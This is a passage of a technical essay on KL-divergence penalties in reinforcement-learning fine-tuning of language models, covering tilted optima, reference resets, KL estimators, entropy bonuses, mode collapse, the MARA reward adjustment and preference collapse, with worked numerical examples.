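| Point mass on D | 2.50 | 2.30 | 1.35 |

Going from two rounds to ten would still raise the mean reward, but the extra divergence costs more than the reward is worth.

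The bracketed term in the first formula, r(x) − β·ln(p(x)/q(x)), is a penalised reward for each output. At the optimum it is 1.67 for all four outputs, so none has a positive advantage for further training to reinforce. If training overshoots and pushes D from 52% to 80%, D's penalised reward drops to 1.46. If the other outputs keep their relative proportions, the penalised reward of each rises to 2.11, and training moves probability back to them.

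The same correction works among outputs with equal rewards. If one correct answer's probability has doubled relative to another's since pretraining, its penalised reward is β·ln 2 lower than the other's. The penalty therefore opposes both random drift and the tendency of ordinary gradients to favour common answers, although a small β does so slowly. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) assumes a vanishingly small but positive β in its analysis because, without a penalty, the model collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

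### Which model the penalty refers to

Many algorithms limit how far the model moves from its previous version, and some also limit how far it moves from the pretrained one. To separate the two effects, suppose that each round maximises

E[r] − a·KL(p, p_prev) − b·KL(p, q),

where p_prev is the model from the previous round. Collecting the logarithms as before gives the optimum

p(x) ∝ p_prev(x)^(a/(a+b)) · q(x)^(b/(a+b)) · exp(r(x)/(a+b)).

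If p_prev is a tilt of q with strength s_(n−1), the new model is also a tilt, with strength

s_n = (a·s_(n−1) + 1)/(a + b).

Setting the old and new strengths equal gives s = 1/b. The distance to this limit shrinks by a factor of a/(a + b) in each round, so starting from q,

s_n = (1/b)·(1 − (a/(a + b))^n).

The coefficient a sets the speed but does not affect the endpoint. When b = 0, there is no endpoint, and the strength grows as n divided by a.

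| Rounds | a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | a = 4.5, b = 0.5 | a = 4.5, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 2.22 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 11.11 |

Both columns with b = 0.5 end at the N = 2 distribution, with an entropy of 0.97 nats. In the last column, entropy falls to 0.05 nats after 50 rounds. The last two columns are almost the same after one round, so a short experiment could easily fail to show the difference between a penalty that sets the endpoint and one that only sets the speed of collapse.

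*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses the case where the reference is not fixed and each round's optimum becomes the next round's reference. Outputs with the same reward keep their original proportions to one another, as in ideal reward-weighting.

A reference that lags behind the model also controls how fast the model moves. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026), the reference is a running average of the model's parameters. After each step it keeps a fraction η of its old value and takes the rest from the current model. Zhang and Ba approximate the KL divergence by a quadratic and assume that the reward gradient g stays constant. In a direction where the Fisher matrix has eigenvalue λ, and with step size α, the gap between model and reference settles at αg/(1 − η + αβλ). The model therefore keeps moving at a fraction (1 − η)/(1 − η + αβλ) of its unpenalised speed. This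 fraction is one half when η = 0.99 and αβλ = 0.01. When η = 1, the reference never moves and the model's speed falls to zero.

PPO's clipping belongs with the a term because it compares the model with the version that generated the current batch. Clipping can still preserve diversity if training stops early enough. In the ideal case, stopping at s = 2 gives the same distribution as converging with β = 0.5. This may explain why, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen threshold.

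### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the fixed reference with a copy of the current model, so each phase adds to the tilt from earlier phases. If every phase converges, the first ends at q·exp(r/β), the second multiplies this by another exp(r/β), and after m phases the tilt has a total strength of m/β. In the four-output example with β = 0.5, entropy is 0.97 nats after one phase, 0.55 after two and 0.07 after five.

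Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the same result and test it. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. One run used β = 0.06 throughout, and the other used β = 0.3 but reset the reference every 200 steps. If each phase between resets converged, the second run should match the first after five phases. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as predicted, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets.

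Ackermann and colleagues also tested whether a gradually weaker penalty could explain this, by keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in phase i. The ideal optimum in each phase is then the same as with resets. This schedule did better than a constant coefficient but did not match resets, so the result in a real network also depends on the path taken to the optimum. They suggest that a recent reference keeps the model in a region where the reward model is accurate.

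Resets did not always help. On the summarisation task, they raised the share of outputs that the gold model preferred to a reference summary from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, but for Qwen2.5-1.5B the share was 82.5% with a fixed reference and 82.0% with resets. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets did better than a fixed reference at one of three model sizes and worse at the other two.

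NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) seems to contradict the prediction that resets narrow a model. The company trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours with several resets, and reports that its methods prevented entropy collapse. Average single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming.

The formula for m phases assumes that each phase converges. With NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.0001, a converged phase would have a strength of 10,000 and multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^10,000, which no realistic run gets near. In the two-penalty formula with a = 1, for example, a thousand rounds give a strength of 1,000 without a fixed reference, 952 with one at b = 0.0001, and 975 if that reference is reset once, halfway through. With such a weak penalty, resetting the reference makes almost no difference to the ideal distribution.

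NVIDIA's rewards in mathematics and science were also right-or-wrong, so an ideal tilt would not narrow the range of correct answers, however strong it became. The run included other measures that can raise entropy: a sampling temperature of 1.2, a higher upper clipping limit, and a filter that dropped prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. The resets also cleared the optimiser's state, and some coincided with changes to the data, the reward or the number of samples. The resets clearly helped the run continue after validation scores fell, but the results don't show that replacing the reference sustained entropy.

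Token entropy can also look healthy while the answers become less varied, as happened with ProRL, which NVIDIA also trained with reference resets.

The usual argument for resetting the reference model is about learning speed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the divergence from a fixed reference eventually dominates the objective and training stalls after a few hundred steps. A fixed penalty is supposed to stop training once the model reaches the optimum. But at β = 0.0001 the ideal penalty is far too weak to cause a stall so early, so part of the problem may lie in how training code estimates the penalty.

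### Estimating the penalty

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so training code estimates KL(p, q) from the texts that the model samples. For each sampled token, let ρ be the reference model's probability for it divided by the current model's. The two most common estimators are

K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the reference gives 0.5 to each. The K1 estimator is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second, while the K3 estimator is 0.14 and 2.39. Weighted by the model's probabilities, both average to the true KL divergence of 0.37. K3 is never negative, and it varies much less than K1 when the two models are close.

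An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient, because changing the model also changes which tokens it samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write the full gradient of an estimator K as

E[∇K] + E[K·∇ln p].

If the code subtracts β·K from the reward, it uses only the second term. If it adds β·K to the loss, it uses only the first. PPO-based training on human feedback traditionally puts the penalty in the reward, and GRPO puts K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with all four combinations:

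| Estimator | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Reverse KL over the whole text | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Partial or full collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable |

K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average and only adds noise. K3 in the reward is worse, because for a one-token output its gradient is that of the reverse KL minus the forward KL, KL(p, q) − KL(q, p), so training lowers the reverse KL but raises the forward KL. The forward KL has no upper limit, and the model can raise it by moving the probability of tokens that the reference uses toward zero. This probably contributed to the collapse, which Shah and colleagues attribute to high bias and variance.

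GRPO's usual combination, K3 in the loss, trains stably but does not have the tilt as its optimum. For one-token outputs the optimum is instead

p(x) = β·q(x)/(k − r(x)),

where the constant k makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the four-output example with β = 0.5, the worst output, A, keeps 8% of the probability, compared with 1% under the tilt.

K3 in the loss can also produce very large gradients. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model, notes that when the current model gives a sampled token much less probability than the reference does, the token's weight in the gradient has no upper limit. If the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.1, that weight is 999. DeepSeek multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was generated, and includes this ratio in the gradient calculation. If the current model generated the token, the weight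 drops to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. At NVIDIA's β of 0.0001, the uncorrected penalty on a token matches an advantage of 1 only if the reference gives that token about 10,000 times the model's probability. Such tokens are rare, but a long run samples many tokens. Occasional gradient spikes could explain why a tiny penalty sometimes disrupts training and why a reset helps.

Shah and colleagues recommend using the K1 estimator in the reward. At β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. The two penalties have different optima, so using the same β for both does not mean that they pull the model equally strongly toward the reference.

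For reasoning models, Zhang and Ba recommend putting the penalty in the loss. The exact gradient of the whole-text divergence penalises each token for every later departure from the reference. If the first word of an answer commits the model to an unusual style, the gradient penalises that word for all the unusual text that follows. In a long chain of reasoning, this makes the signal for each token very noisy. A token-level penalty counts only each token's own departure, but it ignores how that token affects later ones. To keep the noise low, they compute the divergence exactly for the most probable tokens and estimate the rest from a sample.

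Together with the moving reference, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% under GRPO to 53.9%. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because the four combinations Shah and colleagues compared do not include a token-level reverse KL with a correct gradient, and Zhang and Ba's gains come from two changes made together.

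When GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, the penalty's effect also depends on where it is applied. If the penalty is part of the reward, the division rescales both and the optimum stays at s = 1/β. If the penalty is in the loss, the division rescales only the reward, and the target becomes a tilt of strength 1/(βσ). In the four-output example with β = 0.5 and an exact reverse-KL penalty, σ falls from 0.91 at the start to 0.49 at s = 2 and 0.23 at s = 4, so the target rises from 2.2 to 4.1 to 8.6. The target always exceeds the model's current s, so the distribution narrows to a single output even though the reference is fixed. In practice, groups with identical rewards eventually limit this narrowing, because they contribute only the penalty to the update. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ackermann and colleagues avoid the problem by not dividing by σ.

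### Fixed and adaptive coefficients

Choosing β in advance is awkward because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the optimal tilt ten times as strong. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, describes how Ziegler and colleagues avoided this in 2019, when they first fine-tuned language models on human preferences. They chose a target for the divergence and adjusted β after each step:

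β_new = β·(1 + 0.1·e), with e = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2.

If the model has moved too far, β grows by at most 2% per step, so doubling it takes at least 35 steps. In the ideal case the result is still a tilt of q, but the target now determines how strong the tilt is. In the four-output example, a target of 0.96 nats leads to β = 0.5. If all rewards were ten times as large, the controller would settle at β = 5, and the distribution would be the same. According to Lambert, runs with different random seeds also end at the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. Developers have since mostly returned to a small constant β, and much reasoning training uses no KL penalty.

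### Whether reasoning training needs the penalty

Some methods, including DAPO (Yu et al., 2025), drop the penalty. The main argument is that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, and the penalty limits how far it can move. A verifier is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so there is less need to stay close to the reference.

The ideal update supports this argument for right-or-wrong rewards. If the reference answers correctly with probability c, unpenalised training converges to the reference restricted to its correct answers, and the divergence is only ln(1/c), or 2.3 nats for c = 10%. With a learned reward and a single best text, the divergence would be the negative log probability of that text, which can easily be hundreds of nats. Lambert shows a run of OLMo-2-7B trained without a penalty, in which the divergence rose at first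 and then wandered while the reward kept climbing.

Experiments with verifiable rewards also tend to favour weak penalties. Lower values of β gave higher accuracy in Shah and colleagues' two stable settings. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with rule-based rewards. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with one, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 72.9% without and 72.4% with. They did not tune β for this task, so a weaker penalty might have lowered the smaller model's accuracy less. When a fallible language model graded the answers instead, the penalty helped both models.

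NVIDIA replies that the case for dropping the penalty mostly applies to base models, which have had no fine-tuning and still have to learn how to write out their reasoning. Its own run started from a model that already reasoned coherently. In a direct comparison, entropy fell sharply under plain GRPO, and adding a penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the fall. In the idealised calculation, a penalty this weak has almost no effect, so the benefit must depend on how the penalty acts in a real network. The result is useful evidence for keeping a very small penalty, but weak evidence about the stronger penalties that the critics object to.

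Stabilising training is a stronger reason to use the penalty than preserving entropy. Large training runs often generate text with a model that is several updates old. In this setting, Shah and colleagues found that training Qwen3-4B was unstable without a penalty, and that adding a penalty with β = 0.005 stabilised it, using either the K1 estimator in the reward or the K3 estimator in the loss.

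Recent open models differ in how they use the penalty, if at all. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps it but varies its strength by subject, and reports that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. Lambert writes that GLM-5 dropped the penalty in 2026 to speed up improvement, and that the Kimi models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. But Ackermann and colleagues list a 2025 Kimi report among those that kept a penalty for stability. The two accounts may refer to different models, or to penalties with different references.

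Lambert and colleagues measured the trade-off for TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. The collapses occurred in tasks with more than ten turns and did not occur in tasks with fewer than five. Lambert attributes them to differences between the model being trained and the one generating the text, which grow in long tasks and when the two run on different software. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens or whole responses on which the two models differ too much. Like the a term above, these methods can keep individual updates safe, but they do not limit how far the model eventually moves from q.

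### Why an entropy bonus is different

An entropy bonus is another way to reward variety. Maximising E[r] + α·H(p) gives

p(x) ∝ exp(r(x)/α),

which is a tilt of the uniform distribution. The reference model has disappeared from the formula, so an unlikely string of random characters counts as much as a fluent sentence with the same reward.

This matters because meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones. Suppose 100 of a vocabulary's 50,000 tokens make sense at each step. Then only one in e^621 of all 100-token texts is sensible throughout. If sensible texts earn a reward of 1 and all others 0, the optimal policy produces mostly sensible text when the entropy bonus has a weight α below about 0.0016, and mostly noise when α is larger.

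A KL penalty contains the same bonus, together with a term that prevents this:

−β·KL(p, q) = β·H(p) + β·E[ln q(x)].

The second term rewards texts to which the reference assigns high probability. This keeps the model fluent, but also favours whatever else was common in the reference's output, including its habits and mistakes.

A small entropy bonus can work in practice because training starts from a fluent model and usually stops long before the optimum, though the results of Cui and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues were mixed. NVIDIA also tried switching a bonus on and off to hold entropy near a target, which worked only with a carefully chosen target. The company preferred a small KL penalty and a higher clipping limit. It also found that lowering the bottom clipping range raised entropy without improving results, so more randomness did not necessarily mean more useful exploration.

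### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty does more than keep training stable. In Bayes' rule, a posterior is proportional to a prior times the likelihood of the evidence. The tilt has this form, with q(x) as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood. Subtracting the highest reward from all rewards ensures that the likelihood does not exceed 1, as required, without changing the tilt.

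For example, let the reward be the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and take two texts that are equally likely under q, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. At β = 1, the optimum gives them 75% and 25%, the same as conditioning q on "inoffensive". At β = 0.5, the shares are 90% and 10%, as if two independent judges had each called the text inoffensive. Repeated reward-weighting counts a single judgement as new evidence in every round, and resetting the reference to the converged model counts it again. The model therefore becomes more and more certain without any new information about the texts.

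Korbak and colleagues infer from this that developers can first decide which distribution they want and then choose how to approximate it, for example with penalised reinforcement learning or by sampling from q and rejecting unsuitable texts. Separating the two steps helps developers tell whether bad results come from a wrong target or a failed approximation. Korbak and colleagues also note that other methods of matching a target distribution work without reinforcement learning, while reward maximisation without the penalty degenerates. They conclude that the penalty explains the success of the usual method better than reward maximisation does.

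They acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. They also don't explain why Bai and colleagues (2022) found that reward during training grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(p, q). This relation follows from the tilt as long as the variance of the reward changes little. The mean reward then rises by about s·Var(r) and the divergence by about s²·Var(r)/2, so the gain in reward is about √(2·Var(r)·KL).

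The weakest part of the argument is the claim that collapse is a fault even when the reward is perfect. Korbak and colleagues write that nobody would want a model to produce only the best text, even if it truly is the best. One can object that a user who asks for one answer should want exactly that. Any randomness lowers the expected reward, and in the four-output example the penalty at β = 0.5 reduces it by 0.34 points compared with always choosing D.

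In a footnote, Korbak and colleagues concede some of this for tasks such as translation and summarisation, but give two reasons to keep a full distribution. First, a model that spreads its probability can show how uncertain it is, whereas a collapsed model is equally confident whether it is right or wrong. This is a real benefit. Second, a language model's most probable output is often poor, and methods that combine many samples do better. That is true of models trained to imitate text, but it does not address the objection, which concerns the output with the highest true reward.

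Variety has value when a user wants several different pictures or several attempts at a hard problem. This is compatible with the objection, because the reward can score the whole set, for example by rewarding an attempt only if it succeeds where the previous ones failed. Repeating an answer then earns no reward, and the best policy is varied even without a KL penalty. A KL penalty preserves whatever variety the reference has, which may not be the kind the user needs. The strongest remaining reason to stay close to the reference is that real rewards are imperfect, and the reference may contain information about quality that the reward model lacks.

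## Which outputs keep their probability under a KL penalty

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference stops a model from narrowing indefinitely, but training can still settle on a very narrow distribution. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings, the optimal distribution is itself narrow. If they are right, better optimisation would not restore the lost variety.

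### The log ratio of two outputs

The penalised optimum is the tilt q(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Dividing its value at output x by its value at output y cancels Z, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(p*(x)/p*(y)) = ln(q(x)/q(y)) + (r(x) − r(y))/β.

An extra β of reward makes up for an output being e times less likely under the reference. In the four-output example with β = 0.5, D has half of C's reference probability and 0.5 more reward. The log of the ratio of D's final probability to C's is −0.69 + 1 = 0.31, so D ends up 1.36 times as probable as C.

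If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their probability ratio at the optimum depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues consider a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a common setting. The log ratio is then 100, so the better output is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as probable. The odds would stay below ten to one only if the two rewards differed by less than 0.0023. Learned reward models are rarely that precise, so their errors could easily determine which output dominates. Few training runs get close to the optimum at such a small β, but the reward pushes them toward it.

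*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, arguing that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because every output the reference can produce keeps some probability. These outputs do keep some probability, but one with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will practically never appear in a sample. The penalty therefore rules out an exact point mass but still allows a distribution that looks just like one.

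### Equal rewards preserve the reference's proportions

When two outputs have the same reward, the second term is zero at every β, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, as it does in ideal reward-weighting. A rare correct answer becomes more probable as wrong answers become less probable, but not relative to a common correct answer. The ratio can be very large for long texts. If the log-probabilities of two correct 200-token solutions differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the more likely solution is e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as probable as the other.

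With right-or-wrong rewards, β only determines how often the model is correct. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that raising the share of correct outputs from c to μ requires

1/β = ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − c)/c).

Going from 10% correct to 90% takes β = 0.23, and going to 99% takes β = 0.15. Lowering β much further would add little accuracy, at least in the ideal case.

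GX-Chen and colleagues count the preserved ratio as a failure, because they call a distribution multimodal only if all its high-reward outputs have high probability. Dymetman treats the reference model's distribution restricted to correct outputs as the natural target, because of all distributions containing only correct outputs, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. Although they agree on the mathematics, they disagree about what a model should do. "Collapse" is misleading here, because any imbalance among correct answers was already present before training.

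In experiments, correct answers do become less varied. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with several solutions, such as colouring a graph. A program checks each response and identifies which solution it contains. They measured the chance that two correct responses to a problem contain different solutions. An ideal update would not change this chance, but for Qwen2.5-3B it fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of task. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training, that number fell to as few as 22, depending on the algorithm.

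The optimum cannot explain this loss, so it probably comes from effects during training, such as ordinary gradients that favour common answers. A KL penalty does not necessarily remove these effects. According to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Gai and colleagues showed in 2025 that penalised training can amplify the reference's imbalance among correct answers.

*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes a KL penalty that compares the trained and reference models only on their correct outputs. This should preserve the original proportions among correct answers without slowing the removal of wrong ones, but it doesn't help rare correct answers become more likely relative to common ones.

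### The coefficient at which two outputs tie

If a rare output y has a higher reward than a common output x, one value of β makes them equally probable. Setting the log ratio to zero gives

β = (r(y) − r(x)) / (ln q(x) − ln q(y)).

GX-Chen and colleagues test this on a toy model that chooses among 100 tokens. Its common high-reward option has a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05 under the reference, while the rarer one has a reward of 1 and a log probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The common option is 1.3 times as likely as the rarer one at β = 0.15, and the rarer option is 1.8 times as likely as the common one at β = 0.10. In the simulation, the rarer option also became the more likely of the two between those settings.

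Adjusting β can make two outputs equally probable, but usually not three or more. In the four-output example, C and D are equally probable at β = 0.72, and B and D at β = 1.37, so no single value makes all three equal. If one output of a pair has both the higher reward and the higher probability under the reference model, no positive β makes the two equally probable.

### Why a forward-KL penalty does not solve the problem

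If p can take any shape, reverse KL, KL(p, target), and forward KL, KL(target, p), are both smallest when p equals the target, so the choice between them makes no difference to the best p. The textbook descriptions of reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering" come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and p must be a single bell curve. Minimising reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, because reverse KL heavily penalises probability in the gap between them. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve over both, because forward KL heavily penalises missing a peak.

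In fine-tuning, the penalty measures distance from the reference, not from the distribution that developers want. Switching to forward KL therefore changes the optimum itself. Apart from a constant, the objective E[r] − β·KL(q, p) equals Σ p(x)·r(x) + β·Σ q(x)·ln p(x). At the maximum, its derivative with respect to each p(x) must equal the same constant Λ, so r(x) + β·q(x)/p(x) = Λ, and

p(x) = β·q(x)/(Λ − r(x)).

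This is the earlier formula for GRPO's usual penalty on one-token outputs, with Λ (which exceeds the highest reward) in place of k. Equal rewards again preserve the reference's ratio, and a small β again concentrates the distribution, as the four-output example shows:

| β | Penalty | A | B | C | D | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Reverse KL | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
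| 0.5 | Forward KL | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | Reverse KL | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | <0.01 |
| 0.01 | Forward KL | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.992 | 0.05 |

Forward KL keeps some probability on every output. As β falls, the probabilities of the worse outputs shrink roughly in proportion to β, whereas under reverse KL they shrink exponentially in 1/β. But at β = 0.5, forward KL gives the best output a larger share than reverse KL does, so "mass covering" is a poor description of it.

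With a forward-KL penalty, most of the probability can even go to outputs that the reference never produces. If we add a fifth output with a reward of 3 and zero probability under q, it gets 66% of the probability at β = 0.5. A reverse-KL penalty would keep its probability at zero.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, defend the textbook view. They blame reverse KL for lost diversity and report that their forward-KL method beats GRPO on pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries. However, they apply the penalty only to questions that the reference model already answers almost perfectly, using correct answers sampled from it beforehand. The method therefore works by rehearsing old successes, as they say. The results are good evidence for rehearsal but do not test the forward-KL optimum.

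The textbook description applies again when a model cannot represent the optimum. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three symbols, which are valid if the first and last symbols match. The model's last symbol depends only on the second, so the model cannot check whether the first and last match. Nine sequences are valid, but at β = 0.2 the reverse-KL solution puts 97% of its probability on three of them, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on one.

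Dymetman also fitted the same restricted model to the valid sequences by minimising forward KL. Its outputs stayed spread out, but only 39% of them were valid, up from about 35% before training. The effect is probably milder in large language models, which are far more flexible.

### Making good outputs tie

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that all good outputs tie. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds a few steps to each batch of training:

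1. Choose a threshold τ and count outputs with a reward of at least τ as good.
2. Among the good outputs in the batch, pick the one with the highest reference probability. This is the anchor, z.
3. Leave the rewards of all other outputs below τ as they are.
4. Give each good output x the reward r(z) + β·(ln q(z) − ln q(x)).
5. Train on the new rewards with the usual KL penalty.

A good output that is rare under the reference earns just enough extra reward to make up for its rarity. In the four-output example with τ = 2, C and D are good and C is the anchor:

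| β | Rewards | C | D | Mean original reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Original | 0.38 | 0.52 | 2.16 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | MARA | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | Original | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | MARA | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 0.69 |

With MARA, a smaller β removes bad outputs without narrowing the choice among good ones. However, differences in reward above the threshold no longer have any effect. At β = 0.1, MARA lowers D's reward from 2.5 to 2.07, although D is the best output.

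τ is easy to choose when outputs are scored only as right or wrong. For learned scores, GX-Chen and colleagues set τ to an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. Some outputs then count as good even when the whole batch is poor, and τ changes as the model improves.

MARA also relies on the reward being accurate for every output above τ. For these outputs, the reward minus the penalty is r(z) − β·ln(p(x)/q(z)), which no longer contains q(x), so the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus among them. Suppose a reward model mistakenly scores a garbled text above τ, and the text is e²⁰⁰ times less likely than the anchor under the reference. The ordinary penalty would reduce its odds relative to the anchor by that factor, but MARA makes it as probable as the anchor. The risk is small with a strict verifier and short answers, and much larger with a learned reward and long texts.

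MARA's optimum gives every acceptable text equal probability, so an answer that can be worded in more ways gets more probability in total. If one answer has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has 10, the first gets 99% of the probability. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid this by storing one verified example of each distinct solution and training on the stored examples equally. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each reward by how often that final outcome appears in the sampled group, so equally good outcomes tend toward equal probability. Both methods need a way to recognise when two texts give the same answer.

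### Experiments with MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. They tried a range of β values and random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced a nearly even split.

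This evidence supports the remedy more strongly than it supports the diagnosis. Both numbers earn the same reward, so the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them and cannot make 2 more likely than 1. The runs that settled on 2 must have moved away from the optimum, probably through random drift.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward. The test used other open-ended prompts and a second reward model, with ten responses to each prompt. RLOO is the policy-gradient method to which they added MARA:

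| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward-KL version had the strongest results, with a clearly higher test reward than RLOO and 0.74 more distinct answers. The reverse-KL version produced 0.26 more distinct answers than RLOO, but this difference could be chance because the standard errors are about 0.25. The reverse-KL version's answers also varied the least in meaning of any model compared.

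The chemistry experiments used REINVENT, which trains a language model to write molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Each run could evaluate 10,000 molecules, and its yield was the number of unique molecules that scored above a threshold. One task accepted any plausible synthesis, and the other allowed only amide couplings, a common type of reaction. REINVENT's parameter σ plays the role of the tilt strength, 1/β. These are the average yields over five runs at a threshold of 0.85:

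| Task | σ | REINVENT | MARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis | 128 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| | 256 | 1,552 | 1,530 |
| | 512 | 1,484 | 1,550 |
| Amide couplings only | 128 | 1,098 | 1,235 |
| | 256 | 1,488 | 1,404 |
| | 512 | 1,054 | 1,341 |

The paper's main comparison uses σ = 128, where MARA outperforms REINVENT on both tasks. At σ = 256 it does worse on both, and REINVENT's best yield on amide couplings is higher than MARA's best. Yields also varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of up to 407.

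At a threshold of 0.80 on the first task, MARA found more molecules than REINVENT (6,834 against 6,569), but they covered fewer structurally separate groups (59 against 67). MARA seems to help find more good molecules at some settings, but the evidence that it broadens the search is weak.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the reference's influence for a different reason. They want a model's answers to reflect how opinion divides among people. Suppose 60% of people prefer tea to coffee. Under the Bradley–Terry model, tea's reward is higher by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. Xiao and colleagues argue that a model asked to suggest a drink should then suggest tea 60% of the time, which corresponds to

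p(x) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r(y)).

A KL penalty produces this distribution only if β = 1 and the reference is uniform. If the reference gives tea a probability of 90%, the optimum at β = 1 gives it 93%. With an evenly split reference and β = 0.1, the optimum gives tea 98%. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the minority's choice practically disappears, and this can happen even if the reward captures people's preferences perfectly.

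The penalty does not always favour the majority. If the reference model suggests tea only 10% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 raises this to just 14%, even though most people prefer tea. As β increases, the optimum shifts from exaggerating the majority's preference to reproducing the reference model's probabilities, whether or not these match that preference.

Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one response almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model divided it more evenly. They suspect this is because the responses differ in length, and longer texts have lower probabilities. If so, these pairs are a poor guide to how the model treats opinions, since many different texts can express the same opinion.

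Their correction replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1. They prove that this is the only regulariser of the general form they consider that gives the desired distribution, apart from added terms that do not affect the optimum. But dropping the KL penalty removes the protection against nonsense. OPT-1.3B's responses no longer read like natural language. Its perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. MARA could fail in the same way wherever its reward model accepts unreadable text.

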